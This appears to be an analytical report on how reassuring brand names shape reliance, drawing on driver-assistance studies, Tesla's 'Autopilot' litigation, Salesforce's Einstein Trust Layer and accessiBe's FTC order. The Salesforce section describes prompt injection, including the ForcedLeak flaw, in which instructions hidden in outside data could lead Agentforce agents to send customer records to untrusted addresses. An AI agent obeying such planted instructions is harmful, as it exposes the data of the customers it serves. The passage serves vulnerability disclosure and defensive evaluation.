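| Knew, after the drive, that it does not respond to cars behind | 89% | 69% | Yes |
| Time with both hands away from the wheel, early in the drive | 61% | 81% | Yes |
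| Time with both hands away from the wheel, whole drive | 77% | 88% | Yes |
| Time with feet away from the pedals, whole drive | 54% | 70% | Yes |
| Took more than five seconds to retake the wheel | 6% | 23% | No (tested at four seconds) |

The figures for hands and feet come from four two-minute stretches of video. Singer and Jenness counted hands as "away" only if neither was touching the wheel or poised within about three inches of it. Super Cruise allows hands-free driving, so these drivers were not misusing it, and the extra hands-off time is a sign of confidence more than over-reliance. The mistaken belief that the car monitors its sides is more worrying, because a driver who holds it may not react when another car drifts into their lane. Both groups used the system for 92% to 93% of the drive and drove at similar speeds.

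The evidence on response times is weaker. Near the halfway point, the system reached the end of the road it could handle and returned control to the driver with a beep and a flashing light on the steering wheel, but no advance warning. The AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety (2020), the motoring charity that sponsored the experiment, reports in its summary that AutonoDrive drivers were more likely to take at least five seconds to respond. This was true in the sample, but the percentages correspond to only about nine people, compared with two in the other group. The researchers tested a four-second cut-off and found no reliable effect of the branding (p = .22, meaning that chance alone would produce a difference at least this large about 22% of the time).

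The set-up also made the response times less reliable. The researcher in the passenger seat often told slow drivers to take the wheel, which shortened the longest times, and some drivers may have waited for that instruction. A German simulator study by Körber, Baseler and Bengler (2018), which Singer and Jenness cite, found slower responses and more crashes among drivers whose introductory materials had promoted trust. But it simulated a more advanced system that does not need the driver's constant attention.

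Driving the car did not correct people's mistakes. The share of DriveAssist participants who wrongly expected the system to slow down for a tight curve rose from 27% before the drive to 62% after it. The two groups' answers about collisions moved closer together, with reliable differences on only three of the eight scenarios after the drive, because the DriveAssist group had become more confident while the AutonoDrive group had not changed reliably. In an earlier simulator study of adaptive cruise control, Beggiato and Krems (2013) found that experience made drivers' beliefs more accurate. Singer and Jenness suggest that their own participants rarely met situations that tested their beliefs.

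Because Singer and Jenness assigned people at random, the difference in branding and training very likely caused the differences in beliefs and hand position. How much the name contributed is unknown, because the text, the pictures, the narrator's tone and the demonstrator's behaviour changed along with it. The researchers acknowledge that they cannot separate these influences. The journal version, *Driver Expectations of a Partial Driving Automation System* (2024), also treats the name and the emphasis of the training as a single "branding condition". To isolate the name's effect, researchers would have to give everyone otherwise identical training and change only the name.

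After the drive, 42% of AutonoDrive participants thought the name made the system sound more capable than it was, compared with 11% of DriveAssist participants. Singer and Jenness suggest that branding may therefore influence even people who recognise it as misleading. That is possible, but they compared whole groups, so the overconfident drivers may have been mostly among the 58% who did not think the name overstated the system's abilities.

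### Regular users

A later IIHS survey partly answers Tesla's objection, because it found that the misconception persisted among Tesla owners who regularly used Autopilot. *Despite warnings, many people treat partially automated vehicles as self-driving* (IIHS, 2022) surveyed about 600 regular users of three driver-assistance systems, roughly 200 for each. The share who were comfortable treating their car as fully self-driving was 53% for Super Cruise, 42% for Autopilot and 12% for Nissan's ProPILOT Assist.

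But the results also make it hard to see the name as the main cause. In the 2018 survey, Autopilot was well ahead and Super Cruise was behind ProPILOT Assist. In the survey of regular users, Super Cruise came first and ProPILOT Assist was a distant last. The two surveys asked different questions, and with about 200 owners per brand, the 11-point gap between Super Cruise and Autopilot has a margin of error of around 10 points. Even so, if names were decisive, Autopilot users should have been far ahead of Super Cruise users, because "Super Cruise" suggests little more than good cruise control.

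The institute thinks design and marketing probably contributed. Super Cruise lets drivers keep their hands off the wheel for long periods, and its television commercials showed drivers clapping along to a song. The owners also differed in age and sex. Most Super Cruise owners were over 50, while a quarter of Autopilot owners were under 35. Men were a majority in both groups but not among ProPILOT owners. People who wanted a car that would drive itself may also have chosen the more capable systems.

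A plausible reading of all three studies is that a system's name shapes what people expect before they use it, and that its design and their own experience matter more afterwards. The institute still lists the name "Autopilot" among the likely influences on that system's users. But on this evidence, if a carmaker changed only the name of a hands-free system, much of the overconfidence would probably remain.

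Design can also counteract overconfidence. Autopilot and Super Cruise both lock out drivers who repeatedly ignore warnings to pay attention. Around 40% of their users reported that the system had at some point switched off and would not restart, though some had confused a temporary suspension with a lockout. Most drivers who had received attention reminders found them helpful.

### California's case against Tesla

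In November 2023, the California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which licenses carmakers and dealers in the state, filed accusations against Tesla over the names "Autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving Capability". The accusations also covered a claim on Tesla's website that the system was designed for trips "with no action required by the person in the driver's seat". According to the department's *DMV Finds Tesla Violated California State Law* (2025), it adopted an administrative law judge's conclusion in December 2025 that both names were misleading and broke state law.

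Electrek's *FSD false advertising case* reports that the judge found the name "Full Self-Driving" to be "actually, unambiguously false" and rejected Tesla's argument that no reasonable person would take it literally. She found that "Autopilot" was not plainly false but exploited an ambiguity, because a reasonable person could believe that a car on Autopilot does not need the driver's constant attention.

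The judge looked at consumer surveys, but she also held that the department may act against misleading advertising without evidence that anyone was deceived. The decision therefore establishes what a reasonable person could believe, but not how many buyers believed it. Tesla sued in February 2026 to overturn the finding. Stocktwits' *Tesla Hits Back At California DMV For Forcing Rebrand* reports the company's argument that the department never proved that California consumers were confused about whether the cars could safely drive without a human at the wheel.

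The judge had proposed suspending Tesla's licences to make and to sell cars in California for 30 days, but the department imposed a much lighter penalty. It permanently stayed the manufacturing suspension and gave Tesla 60 days to address its use of "Autopilot" before the dealer licence suspension would take effect. Tesla had already changed the other name to "Full Self-Driving (Supervised)". On 17 February 2026, the department announced that Tesla had stopped using "Autopilot" in its California marketing and would keep both licences (California DMV, *Tesla Takes Corrective Action to Avoid DMV Suspension*, 2026).

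No study appears to have measured whether Tesla's new wording changed buyers' beliefs. Sales figures would be a poor substitute, because Tesla changed its pricing at the same time, and either change could explain a rise or fall in the number of people paying for Full Self-Driving. Electrek's *Tesla avoids 30 day California sales suspension after dropping misleading Autopilot marketing* (2026) notes that the department's deadline coincided with the end of the $8,000 one-time purchase option, which left only a $99 monthly subscription.

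Tesla has since renamed the system "Tesla Assisted Driving" in China, as Electrek's *Tesla now calls FSD Tesla Assisted Driving in China* (2026) reported in May. In October it made a similar change in Europe, which Claims Journal's *Tesla Drops 'Self-Driving' Branding to Appease Europe Regulators* (2026) describes as an attempt to help win approval for the system. The Dutch vehicle authority, RDW, had already approved it as "FSD Supervised", but told the public that a car with this system "is not self-driving". Tesla's American website still used "Full Self-Driving (Supervised)" in October, according to the Chinese news site TMTPost (2026).

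A separate lawsuit shows how hard it is to establish what buyers relied on. California customers are suing Tesla over its claim that cars sold since October 2016 had all the hardware needed for full self-driving. In 2025 a federal judge allowed thousands of them to sue as a group. The judge reasoned that people considering an expensive driving package had very likely visited Tesla's website, because Tesla sells directly to customers, without independent dealers (Tushnet, 2025, *class certification partly granted in Tesla self-driving case*).

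An appeals court threw out that order on 16 October 2026. According to Claims Journal's *Appeals Court Blocks Class Actions Over Tesla's Self-Driving Claims* (2026), the judges found too many individual questions about what each buyer had seen before the purchase. They did not rule on whether Tesla's claim was false, and the case continues. Law360's *Tesla Drivers Urge Full 9th Circ. To Save False Ad Class* reports that the drivers have asked the full court to reconsider. Few sellers control their marketing as closely as Tesla, but the plaintiffs still could not show that every buyer had seen the statement. It would be even harder to show that a buyer would have checked more without it.

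### From drivers to buyers of other AI products

Almost all AutonoDrive participants knew that they had to supervise the car, but after the drive more than half still believed that it responded to vehicles at its sides. This is the most useful finding for other purchases, because a procurement officer may similarly know that staff must review an AI tool's answers and still assume that a branded safety layer catches errors it was never built to detect. Accurate documentation may not prevent this mistake. The AutonoDrive materials stated the system's limits correctly but presented them in a way that left many people with the wrong idea.

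The drive was like a short pilot in which nothing goes wrong. It raised participants' confidence even in abilities the system lacked and the route never tested. A buyer who tests an AI product only on easy cases could make the same mistake, so a good pilot should include cases where the product is likely to fail. Similar caution applies to sales demonstrations. Participants who had ridden along with a demonstrator kept their feet away from the pedals 79% of the time, compared with 58% for the booklet group and 49% for the video group, and they were the least likely to retake the wheel within four seconds.

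The size of these effects does not carry over to AI purchasing. Participants were judging how closely to watch a machine they were using, not reviewing a vendor, so the extra 11 percentage points of hands-off time is no basis for estimating how many questions or tests a purchasing team would drop. A team with specialists may also be harder to sway with a name.

Other differences could make buyers more vulnerable than drivers. A driver who stops supervising the car risks being hurt in a crash, while the people who choose an AI product for a hospital or a city are often not the ones its mistakes will harm. Cars with partial automation also warn inattentive drivers and may shut the system off, but a purchasing team that skips a test may get no warning.

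The names also differ in that "Autopilot" describes what a product can do, while a safety feature's name, such as "Trust Layer," describes what the feature protects against. Drivers can see within minutes whether a car stays in its lane, but serious failures seldom test a safety layer, so experience may do even less to correct a buyer's false impression.

Legal protection is also less specific outside the car market. California law bars carmakers from misleading customers about how much of the driving a car can do itself. For most other AI products, regulators have to rely on general consumer law, as the Federal Trade Commission did when it acted over claims that an AI widget made websites legally compliant.

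## A named safety layer in business software: Salesforce's Einstein Trust Layer

Companies use Salesforce's software to keep customer records, sales leads and support cases. Salesforce has added features based on large language models (LLMs), the text-generating systems behind chatbots. Many of these models belong to other companies, such as OpenAI, so a feature that drafts a reply to a customer may have to send that customer's details outside Salesforce. Salesforce brands its protections around this exchange as the Einstein Trust Layer. On some newer pages, it is called the Agentforce Trust Layer.

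Salesforce publishes a lot about the layer, from beginners' lessons to contract documentation, so a buyer can check what the name covers. Its *Agentforce Privacy FAQ* (2025) defines the layer as "a set of agreements, security technology, and data and privacy controls", so the name covers contracts as well as software. Not every part applies to every product.

### How a request passes through the layer

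Salesforce's *Follow the Prompt Journey*, a lesson on the company's training site, uses the example of a support worker at a credit card company who wants a suggested reply to a customer. The software starts with a template and adds the customer's name, address and history, and relevant help articles. It then replaces the personal details with placeholders such as NAME_1, attaches instructions for how the model should behave, and sends the text to the model.

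Salesforce's *Follow the Response Journey* describes how the model's reply returns to the user. The layer scores the reply for toxic language, restores the real names and logs each step. The support worker then reads the draft and decides whether to send it.

Agents on Agentforce, Salesforce's platform for AI agents, can look up records and carry out a series of tasks on their own, so an employee may not read each answer before it goes out. Agents therefore need the layer's protections more than drafting tools do, but they don't get all of them.

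### What each part does

**Grounding** fills the template with data from the customer's own records to address the risk that the model will invent an answer. Salesforce builds it into the templates it supplies. Salesforce's *Trust Layer*, a guide for developers, lists grounding as a way "to ensure accuracy", but also recommends that a person check most responses because models can still make things up. Retrieval follows the customer's existing access permissions, and the customer is responsible for setting those permissions well and keeping the records up to date.

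**Data masking** replaces personal details with placeholders before the text reaches the model's provider. According to Salesforce's *Explore Large Language Model Data Masking*, it is on by default for certain types of data once the customer has set up the AI features with Data 360, Salesforce's data platform. Masking may also hide a ten-digit order number because it looks like a phone number, leaving the model unable to tell which order to summarise. Salesforce warns in its developer documentation that no detection model is 100% accurate. Masking also limits all models, even those that could handle more, to 65,536 tokens (short pieces of text) at a time, which gives some customers a reason to turn it off.

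Salesforce itself has turned masking off for agents. Its *LLM Data Masking* explains that masking slowed agents down and hid details they needed. For example, an agent asked to find accounts similar to a given one has to see that account's details. The trade-off is reasonable, but Salesforce kept the brand name. *Inside the Einstein Trust Layer* (2023) told developers that "every single LLM generation is created through the Trust Layer" and listed masking first among the things the layer does. A customer who learned about the layer then and bought agents later would get the same name without the masking.

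Salesforce discloses the change in its privacy FAQ and in several lessons. But another lesson, *Secure Agents with the Einstein Trust Layer*, tells marketers that the layer automatically masks card numbers, phone numbers and addresses in agents' conversations. Masking may work differently in the marketing product this lesson covers, but the notices in the other lessons don't mention an exception.

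**Zero data retention** is a set of agreements that forbid outside model providers from storing customers' data or training on it. The agreements apply automatically to the models Salesforce supplies. When customers bring their own model, their own contract with the provider governs instead. Providers can still receive customers' data under zero retention, and if masking is off, an agent's request can reach them with real names in it.

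OpenAI normally keeps prompts for a while to look for abuse. The zero-retention agreements prevent this, so Salesforce has to do that monitoring itself. Zero retention also applies only to the outside provider, and Salesforce keeps the prompt and the reply in its own audit trail.

**Toxicity scoring** checks text for hateful, violent, sexual or profane language. Salesforce's *Toxicity Scoring with Models API* states that it runs by default on text generated through this developer interface. It returns a flag and a score from 0 to 1, which the customer's application must handle. A negative flag means the model found nothing toxic, but the text may still be toxic. Salesforce has listed English, French, Italian, German, Spanish and Japanese as supported languages.

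The lesson for marketers describes the layer as blocking toxic replies. That may be true of the marketing product, but a customer who expects blocking in an application built on the developer interface would have to add it. Salesforce's *Meet the Agentforce Trust Layer* goes further and describes toxic language detection as scanning prompts and responses "for accuracy". None of the documented toxicity categories covers accuracy, so a polite reply that quotes the wrong interest rate would pass the scan.

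Two defences address **prompt injection**, in which someone feeds a model instructions that its owner did not intend it to follow. The first, prompt defence, adds cautionary instructions to the text sent to the model. It is available only in Prompt Builder, Salesforce's tool for making templates, and in two related interfaces. The second, described in Salesforce's *Prompt Injection Detection*, is software that estimates the probability that a user's prompt is an attack, so that the system can intervene before the prompt reaches an agent.

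The article claims "high accuracy" for this approach but gives no detection rate, false-alarm rate or default setting. The detection rate matters because attackers can try repeatedly. If a filter caught 95% of attempts (an invented figure) and each attempt were independent, the chance of at least one getting through in 20 attempts would be 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. *SFR Guard* describes tests of Salesforce's guard models on public data and on traffic from the company's own employees, but a model that does well on average on such data may do worse against an attacker who adapts.

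In an older white paper on prompt injection, Salesforce's security team acknowledged that there is "no certain method to prevent such attacks", because language models do not clearly separate instructions from data. The article on the detector still ends by inviting customers to "Embrace AI with confidence", knowing that their Salesforce system "defends against prompt injection".

The audit trail records the prompt, the unfiltered reply, the toxicity scores and users' feedback, so a company can reconstruct what happened. The records go to Data 360, which the customer has to set up, and someone has to read them. According to the lesson on the response journey, the trail lets the support worker "be sure her customer's data is protected", but a log does not prevent leaks, even if it can help show that one happened.

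### The marketing and the contract

The lessons contain the most reassuring claims, including that customers "don't have to worry" about where their data might end up and that "All of our solutions are safe". The same lessons open with a notice that some of the features they describe are unreleased and that customers should base purchases on what is currently available. Salesforce's *SFDC Terms of Use* (2025) makes this a contract term, under which customers agree that their purchases do not depend on future features or on the company's public comments about them.

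Salesforce's *Einstein Platform Security, Privacy and Architecture* (2026) formally documents the security controls for Agentforce and the Einstein products. It lists independent audits and certificates, including a SOC 2 report and an ISO 42001 certificate that cover Agentforce, but does not mention the Trust Layer, data masking, toxicity scoring or prompt injection. According to the privacy FAQ, Agentforce uses the Trust Layer in addition to the controls in this document. Buyers therefore cannot assume that auditors who examined Agentforce's security controls also tested the branded protections, and those who want a contractual commitment to masking should ask for it in writing.

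The two sets of documents also differ on what data customers may use. The developer guide gives social security numbers as an example of what the layer masks, and the lessons mention credit card numbers. The formal documentation prohibits customers from submitting card numbers to any of these services and government identification numbers to almost all of them. Together, the documents suggest that masking is a backup for data customers should not have submitted, but a buyer who had seen only the lessons could easily take it as permission to submit card numbers.

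The customer is largely responsible for the results. The privacy FAQ states that the "Customer assumes all responsibility for Agent output", and the formal documentation requires a human to make any final decision that has legal or similarly significant effects. Salesforce's *Best Practices for Building Secure Agentforce Service Agents* describes a "shared responsibility model" in which Salesforce secures the platform and supplies guardrails and ready-made actions, while the customer's administrators decide what data an agent can see, what it can do and how users prove who they are.

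This division makes sense because Salesforce cannot know which records a particular company's agent needs. Brian Soby, co-founder of the security company AppOmni, defended it in IT Brew's *What experts think about Agentforce's data privacy* (2025). If an agent can do something, he said, "it's because the customer gave them the ability to do it". He still advised customers to do a meaningful security evaluation. The brand name covers only Salesforce's share of the security work, and an agent with too much access can do damage even if every part of the layer works as documented.

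### ForcedLeak

On 28 July 2025, the security firm Noma Security reported a flaw in Agentforce to Salesforce. Instructions hidden in data from outside the company could have exposed customer records. According to Nudge Security's *ForcedLeak indirect prompt injection in Salesforce Agentforce* (2025), Salesforce enforced a fix on 8 September, six weeks after the report, and the flaw was made public on 25 September. The Hacker News gave its severity as 9.4 out of 10, though Noma had demonstrated a possible attack, not an actual theft.

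Salesforce released patches that stop agents from sending output to untrusted web addresses. In a statement printed in Infosecurity Magazine's *Critical Vulnerability in Salesforce AgentForce Exposed*, the company called prompt injection "a complex and evolving area" and said it would keep investing in security controls and working with researchers. Its alert to customers described the new restriction as protecting data "after a successful prompt injection". The fix therefore limits the damage from successful injections without having to catch every one, which is sound engineering but a more modest aim than the marketing suggests.

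Most of the layer had little to do with the ForcedLeak flaw. The retention agreements bind only model providers. Toxicity scoring looks for offensive language, and the audit trail could have helped only afterwards. Masking was off for agents, and its main purpose is to hide data from the model's provider. The defences against prompt injection were more relevant, but Salesforce describes its detector as scoring what users type, and the instructions in ForcedLeak came from outside data.

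So Salesforce's marketing named the category of risk that the flaw belonged to, but its technical description of the detector arguably didn't cover the flaw. The point is arguable because the older white paper also lists ways of isolating untrusted text from the rest of a prompt. A buyer who read "defends against prompt injection" as covering instructions in stored data would have misunderstood the feature's scope, though the wording encouraged that reading. Salesforce had promoted the feature under the layer's name for some time. A session at its 2024 conference, *Enhance AI Content Safety with the Einstein Trust Layer*, taught administrators how to detect injection attacks with the layer.

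Salesforce shares this weakness with other vendors. Itay Ravia, head of the security research group Aim Labs, told The Hacker News that ForcedLeak was a variant of an attack his group had already disclosed in a Microsoft product, and called such flaws "endemic" to agents that retrieve documents. In April 2026, the OECD's *Prompt Injection Attacks Lead to Data Leaks in Microsoft and Salesforce AI* recorded further injection flaws, which Capsule Security had found in both Agentforce and Microsoft's Copilot Studio. Both companies patched them. A buyer who switched vendors because of ForcedLeak might still have faced the same risk.

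ForcedLeak shows that the layer covers less than its name suggests. It does not show that any customer relied on the name or would have found the flaw by checking more carefully. A specialist firm found the flaw, and few purchasing teams could have done the same.

### What a reviewer could have asked

A reviewer could have learned much about where the layer's protection ended by asking the right questions, without discovering ForcedLeak. Some of the answers are in Salesforce's published documents.

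| Question before purchase | Answer in Salesforce's documents |
|---|---|
| Does masking apply to the agents we are buying? | No, according to the privacy FAQ and several lessons. One lesson states the opposite. |
| Do the retention terms cover a model we bring ourselves? | No. |
| Does the toxicity check block a reply or only flag it? | It flags replies in the developer interface. The lesson for marketers describes blocking. |
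| Does injection detection examine outside data that an agent reads? | Unclear. The article on the detector describes scoring users' prompts. |
| What share of attacks does the detector catch, and how often does it raise a false alarm? | The article on the detector gives no figures. |
| Did the independent audits test the Trust Layer's own features? | Unclear. The formal documentation lists audits of Agentforce but does not mention the layer. |
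| Who is responsible if an agent gives a harmful answer? | The customer. |

Timing affects how much credit the documents deserve. The privacy FAQ appeared in June 2025, a month before Noma's report, so a customer who bought agents earlier might have had less information. The white paper's admission about prompt injection was older, and its readers had good reason to ask what would happen after an injection succeeded, which is the problem Salesforce's patch addressed.

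A reviewer would have to go beyond the documents to resolve the unclear answers. SOC 2 reports are available on request and might settle the question about audits. In a pilot, the buyer could test the detector by placing harmless instructions in dummy records and seeing whether the agent follows them. Passing would not prove the agent safe, but the buyer would learn more from a failure than from any of the published descriptions.

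### How other vendors qualify their safeguards

ServiceNow, another large maker of business software, calls its protective layer Now Assist Guardian. The name sounds at least as reassuring as "Trust Layer", but ServiceNow's *Configure prompt injection attack protection* also gives practical details that Salesforce's article on its detector does not. Injection detection is on by default for the built-in AI functions, which ServiceNow calls skills, except for "Platform" skills. It is off by default for skills that customers build. By default, the software blocks and logs any attack it detects. An administrator can see from these defaults that a custom skill needs attention, but not how many attacks the software catches.

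In its terms for AI products, the software company Certinia calls its safeguards, filters and guardrails "supportive measures only", says they do not guarantee legal compliance, and makes customers solely responsible for reviewing what the AI produces. This is much clearer than the claim in Salesforce's training material that all solutions are safe, but it would be unfair to compare training material with a contract. Salesforce's privacy FAQ makes customers responsible for agents' output just as firmly, so customers of both companies bear much of the risk that the safeguards fail.

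### Did customers rely on the name?

Some people outside Salesforce came to believe that the layer does more for agents than the company's FAQ supports. Härtfelder, in *Salesforce*, a report for the German technology site heise, described the layer as replacing personal data with placeholders when an agent handles a request. destinationCRM's *Secure Your Agentic AI Implementations Now* likewise said the layer ensures that agents mask private data sent to model providers. Even PromptArmor, a security firm, made a similar assumption in *One key way Salesforce mitigates AI risk*, which recommends masking as a way to limit what a compromised agent can reveal.

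These are the beliefs of writers and specialists, not of customers deciding what to buy. They may also come more from Salesforce's presentations and lessons than from the name. People can also believe that a protection exists without trusting it to work. Härtfelder, for example, doubted that the checks would be reliable in practice and pointed out that masking works only if the software recognises all the sensitive information.

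Customers also appear to have kept asking questions. Before Salesforce automated the work, its security staff answered about 1,500 ad hoc security questions about its products every month. However, that figure covers all the company's products, and nobody knows how many questions there would have been without the Trust Layer brand. It also doesn't show whether people asked about the right things.

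Interviews in IT Brew support the same conclusion. In October 2025, Evan Dunn, head of marketing at the sales technology company TitanX, wondered whether customers' data stayed under Salesforce's control or passed through another company's model. Salesforce had answered that question in its FAQ four months earlier. Evidently, Dunn had not seen the answer, and the brand had not settled the question for him.

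The security company Varonis claims in *Salesforce Agentforce* that many Salesforce users do not realise they have a role in protecting their own data. If that is true, a name like "Trust Layer" is a plausible cause. But Varonis offers no figures, and because it sells data security, it has an interest in customers believing they need more of it.

Salesforce's decision to turn masking off for agents could provide better evidence. Researchers could compare customers' security reviews from before and after the change, though no such comparison appears to have been published. Reviewers who asked again about personal data when their companies moved from drafting tools to agents would have been checking what the layer did. Carrying over an earlier approval because the layer had the same name would be displacement. It would also be over-reliance, because the approval rested on a protection that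 agents no longer had.

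## An AI widget sold as legal compliance: accessiBe

Salesforce tells its customers that they share responsibility for security, but accessiBe, an Israeli company founded in 2018, sold businesses an AI product that was supposed to do their compliance work for them. The product, accessWidget, is a script that a business adds to its website to make the site usable by people with disabilities. In 2025 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices deceptive advertising, barred the company from making unsupported claims about the widget.

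The Americans with Disabilities Act (ADA) requires businesses that serve the public to be accessible, and plaintiffs file thousands of lawsuits a year over websites they cannot use. The usual technical standard for websites is the Web Content Accessibility Guidelines (WCAG), which has three levels. The FTC's *Complaint* explains that a site meets the widely used middle level, AA, only if everything on it satisfies every relevant criterion for levels A and AA. A site therefore remains non-compliant even if a product removes most of its barriers.

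### What the script can and cannot repair

When a visitor opens a page, the script changes how the page looks and behaves in the browser but leaves the website's own code unchanged. This works for many display problems. For example, a visitor with poor eyesight can use the widget's menu to raise the contrast between text and background, because this adjustment doesn't depend on what the text means.

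Describing an image is harder. Blind visitors use screen readers, which read a page aloud and rely on a written description attached to each image. The FTC found pictures of filet mignon and bison filets with descriptions such as "Brown bread on white ceramic plate". The software's description is a guess, but the restaurant knows what the dish is and could write an accurate one in seconds.

The widget did not repair PDF files, audio or video unless the customer bought additional services. It also did not fix booking or payment pages on another company's domain unless that company used the widget too, so a blind shopper might be able to choose a product but not pay for it.

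### What accessiBe promised

The advertising did not allow for such gaps. One video promised that any business could meet ADA and WCAG requirements "in 48 hours for only $490 per year". accessiBe claimed that the menu of display settings handled 30% of WCAG's requirements, the AI handled the other 70%, and a new scan every 24 hours kept the site compliant. In another video, the company's former chief executive gave the figures as 20% and 80%. Unlike TRUSTe, a privacy-seal company that the FTC had pursued earlier, accessiBe was vouching for its own product.

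The FTC alleged that these claims were false, misleading or unsubstantiated. Its manual tests of customers' websites found reservation forms that trapped people navigating by keyboard, and a five-star rating that a screen reader announced as a "previous" button. The FTC reported failures "in a number of instances" but gave no failure rate, so its tests are enough to refute a promise about any website but don't establish how often the widget fails. Its more damaging allegation is that accessiBe's own manual testers had found errors on nearly all the sites they examined.

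The company also paid for favourable reviews. It gave the site Webdesigner Depot $1,900 for an article that accessiBe approved before publication, and paid $850 for another on uxplanet.org. Webdesigner Depot disclosed the relationship in small print at the end of the article, and only after readers complained. According to the FTC, accessiBe sometimes asked publishers to leave out the word "sponsored", and it hired a marketing company to produce similar reviews and push criticism down Google's search results.

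Because of these payments, a small-business owner who read seemingly independent reviews could have been reading the seller's advertising without knowing it. Reading reviews is an easy and sensible check for a small business, so buyers who were misled had not necessarily failed to check.

### The order and accessiBe's response

The FTC's *Decision and Order* took effect in April 2025 and will last at least 20 years. accessiBe had to pay $1 million, which the FTC may use for refunds. The company may not claim that its automated products can make or keep any website WCAG-compliant unless it has reliable evidence. It must disclose its ties to reviewers and tell buyers before they pay that the widget does not repair other companies' domains. Each violation could bring a penalty of up to $51,744, according to the FTC.

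Roselli (2025), in *FTC Catches up to #accessiBe*, dismissed the payment as "the cost of doing business". The payment would refund about 2,040 one-year subscriptions at $490 each, while accessiBe advertises that more than 100,000 websites use its products. The restrictions on what the company can claim probably matter more to future buyers than the payment does.

accessiBe settled without admitting the allegations. In accessiBe's *FTC Settlement Statement*, the company attributes them largely to outdated information from 2019 to 2022 and flawed testing. accessiBe's *Our response to the FTC settlement* adds that the company and outside experts could not reproduce many of the alleged errors. Websites change, so a failure to reproduce an error later is weak evidence that it never existed. In neither statement does the company address what its own testers had found.

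The company also points out that the FTC did not challenge the widget's ability to make websites comply with the ADA. The performance claims in the complaint do concern WCAG, but the order requires evidence for any claim about the product's benefits or performance, which would include a claim about the ADA. *Concurring Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson* (Ferguson, 2025), joined by Commissioner Melissa Holyoak, limits the two commissioners' endorsement by taking no position on whether website owners must ensure that the outside domains they use are accessible.

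### Lawsuits against websites with widgets

Three organisations counted how many of the websites that plaintiffs sued over in 2025 had an accessibility widget. Their figures cover widgets from all vendors, not just accessiBe.

| Who counted | Accessibility suits in 2025 | Suits against sites with a widget | Share | The counter's interest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UsableNet | 5,114 | 1,416 | 28% | Sells accessibility services |
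| EcomBack | 3,948 | 983 | 25% | Is an accessibility company |
| Accessibility.com | 1,432 | About 530 | 37% | Offers its full report in exchange for a business email address |

The first row is the sum of the monthly figures in UsableNet's *2025 Year-End Digital Accessibility Lawsuit Report*. UsableNet's *2024 Year End ADA Web Lawsuit Report* gives a comparable figure of 1,023 for 2024. EcomBack's figures come from *Who gets sued* (LoPresti, 2026), which reports that the widget share in EcomBack's data also rose, from 22.65% in 2024. The last row comes from Accessibility.com's *2025 Website Accessibility Lawsuit Recap*.

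The totals differ partly because the organisations count different things. UsableNet, for instance, includes suits over mobile apps and video, and stopped counting on 15 December. Launey and Vu (2026) of Seyfarth Shaw, a law firm that defends businesses in these cases, found 3,117 website suits in federal courts, close to UsableNet's 3,195. This is only a partial check because they did not count widgets. The widget shares therefore come only from organisations that stand to gain customers or contacts from the subject. FTC (2025) correspondence shows that UsableNet also supported the action against accessiBe.

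UsableNet concludes that widgets "do not reduce legal risk", but its figures cannot establish this without the share of comparable websites that use a widget. Suppose that 25% of sued sites have one. If only 10% of comparable sites use widgets, sites with widgets are sued at three times the rate of sites without them. If 40% use them, sites with widgets are sued at half the rate, which could mean that widgets deter lawsuits.

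Even knowing the missing share would not settle the matter, because businesses that expect a lawsuit may be more likely to buy a widget. UsableNet found that 1,427 of the federal suits in 2025, or 45%, were against companies that plaintiffs had sued before. Some of those companies may have installed a widget in response to the first suit.

The counts do show that a widget is no guarantee against a lawsuit. accessiBe now says on its website that a widget does not protect an online shop from lawsuits, and that such tools do not fix problems in the underlying code.

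### Customers who sued the sellers

A disabled visitor who sues over an inaccessible website sues the shop that runs it, whatever the shop's widget vendor promised. In June 2024, Tribeca Skin Center, a New York dermatology practice, tried to recover some of the cost of being sued by filing a class action against accessiBe. LFLegal (2024) reports that the practice had bought a one-year subscription, relying on accessiBe's promises. Two other businesses, Dillon Music and Safe Life Defense, later joined the case.

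All three customers had installed the widget before visitors sued them, according to the newsletter article *Two SDNY Decisions in One Week Show Courts Are Done Messing around* (2026). They then asked accessiBe for the legal support it had advertised. The company sent an audit report describing the site as compliant, told them the lawsuit was invalid and referred them to outside lawyers, whom the customers would have to pay themselves.

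In March 2026, a federal judge in New York dismissed most of the businesses' claims. He held that they were bound by accessiBe's terms of service. Under those terms, accessiBe supplied the product "as is" and capped its liability at $50 or six months' fees, whichever was greater. On the $490 plan, the cap would be $245. accessiBe itself puts a typical settlement of an accessibility suit at $5,000 to $25,000, so the cap would cover 1% to 5% of one.

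The judge did let the businesses pursue their claim that accessiBe had broken a contractual promise of full compliance. New York law does not let a seller use a nominal cap on liability to avoid paying for gross negligence. He found gross negligence plausible because the businesses alleged that accessiBe's own testers had found errors on nearly all sites. The businesses have not yet had to prove any of this.

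A florist called BloomsyBox has brought a similar suit against UserWay, a rival widget company. LFLegal's *Another Web Access Overlay Company Sued by a Small Business* (2025) reports that BloomsyBox subscribed in July 2023 after reading UserWay's advertising, and that a blind visitor sued BloomsyBox that December. In February 2026, a magistrate judge recommended letting BloomsyBox pursue claims of consumer fraud and negligent misrepresentation under Delaware law. The New York judge had rejected a consumer-protection claim because accessiBe sells to businesses, so legal protection for a business that believed an advertisement may depend on the state.

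accessiBe advertises that no customer "has ever lost a court case" because the widget failed to support a site's accessibility. By its own account, though, 97% of accessibility cases settle. A business that settles has not lost in court, but it has still paid.

There is better evidence that the widget can help a defence. According to an accessiBe case study, a federal judge dismissed a suit against David Hidalgo, a New York plastic surgeon, citing his site's use of a widget as one of several measures that made the alleged problems unlikely to recur. The glasses retailer Moscot won a dismissal in March 2026 after working with an accessibility firm for almost three years and investigating every barrier the plaintiff had alleged. The plaintiff offered no evidence in reply (Egan, 2026).

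### Did the widget replace repairs?

accessiBe invited displacement more openly than any other seller so far. Its website compared the widget with manual services costing as much as $60,000 a year, and the paid Webdesigner Depot review praised a process with "no human intervention". Repairing a website involves some due diligence, because finding the barriers requires testing the site. A business that accepted the offer gave up both the testing and the repairs but remained liable for the result.

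It is much harder to establish how many businesses would have made repairs without the widget. Some owners may have cancelled or postponed repairs because they had it, which would be displacement, but others may never have intended to make any. An owner who had just received a legal threat may have wanted something to show the other side's lawyer, whether or not it worked.

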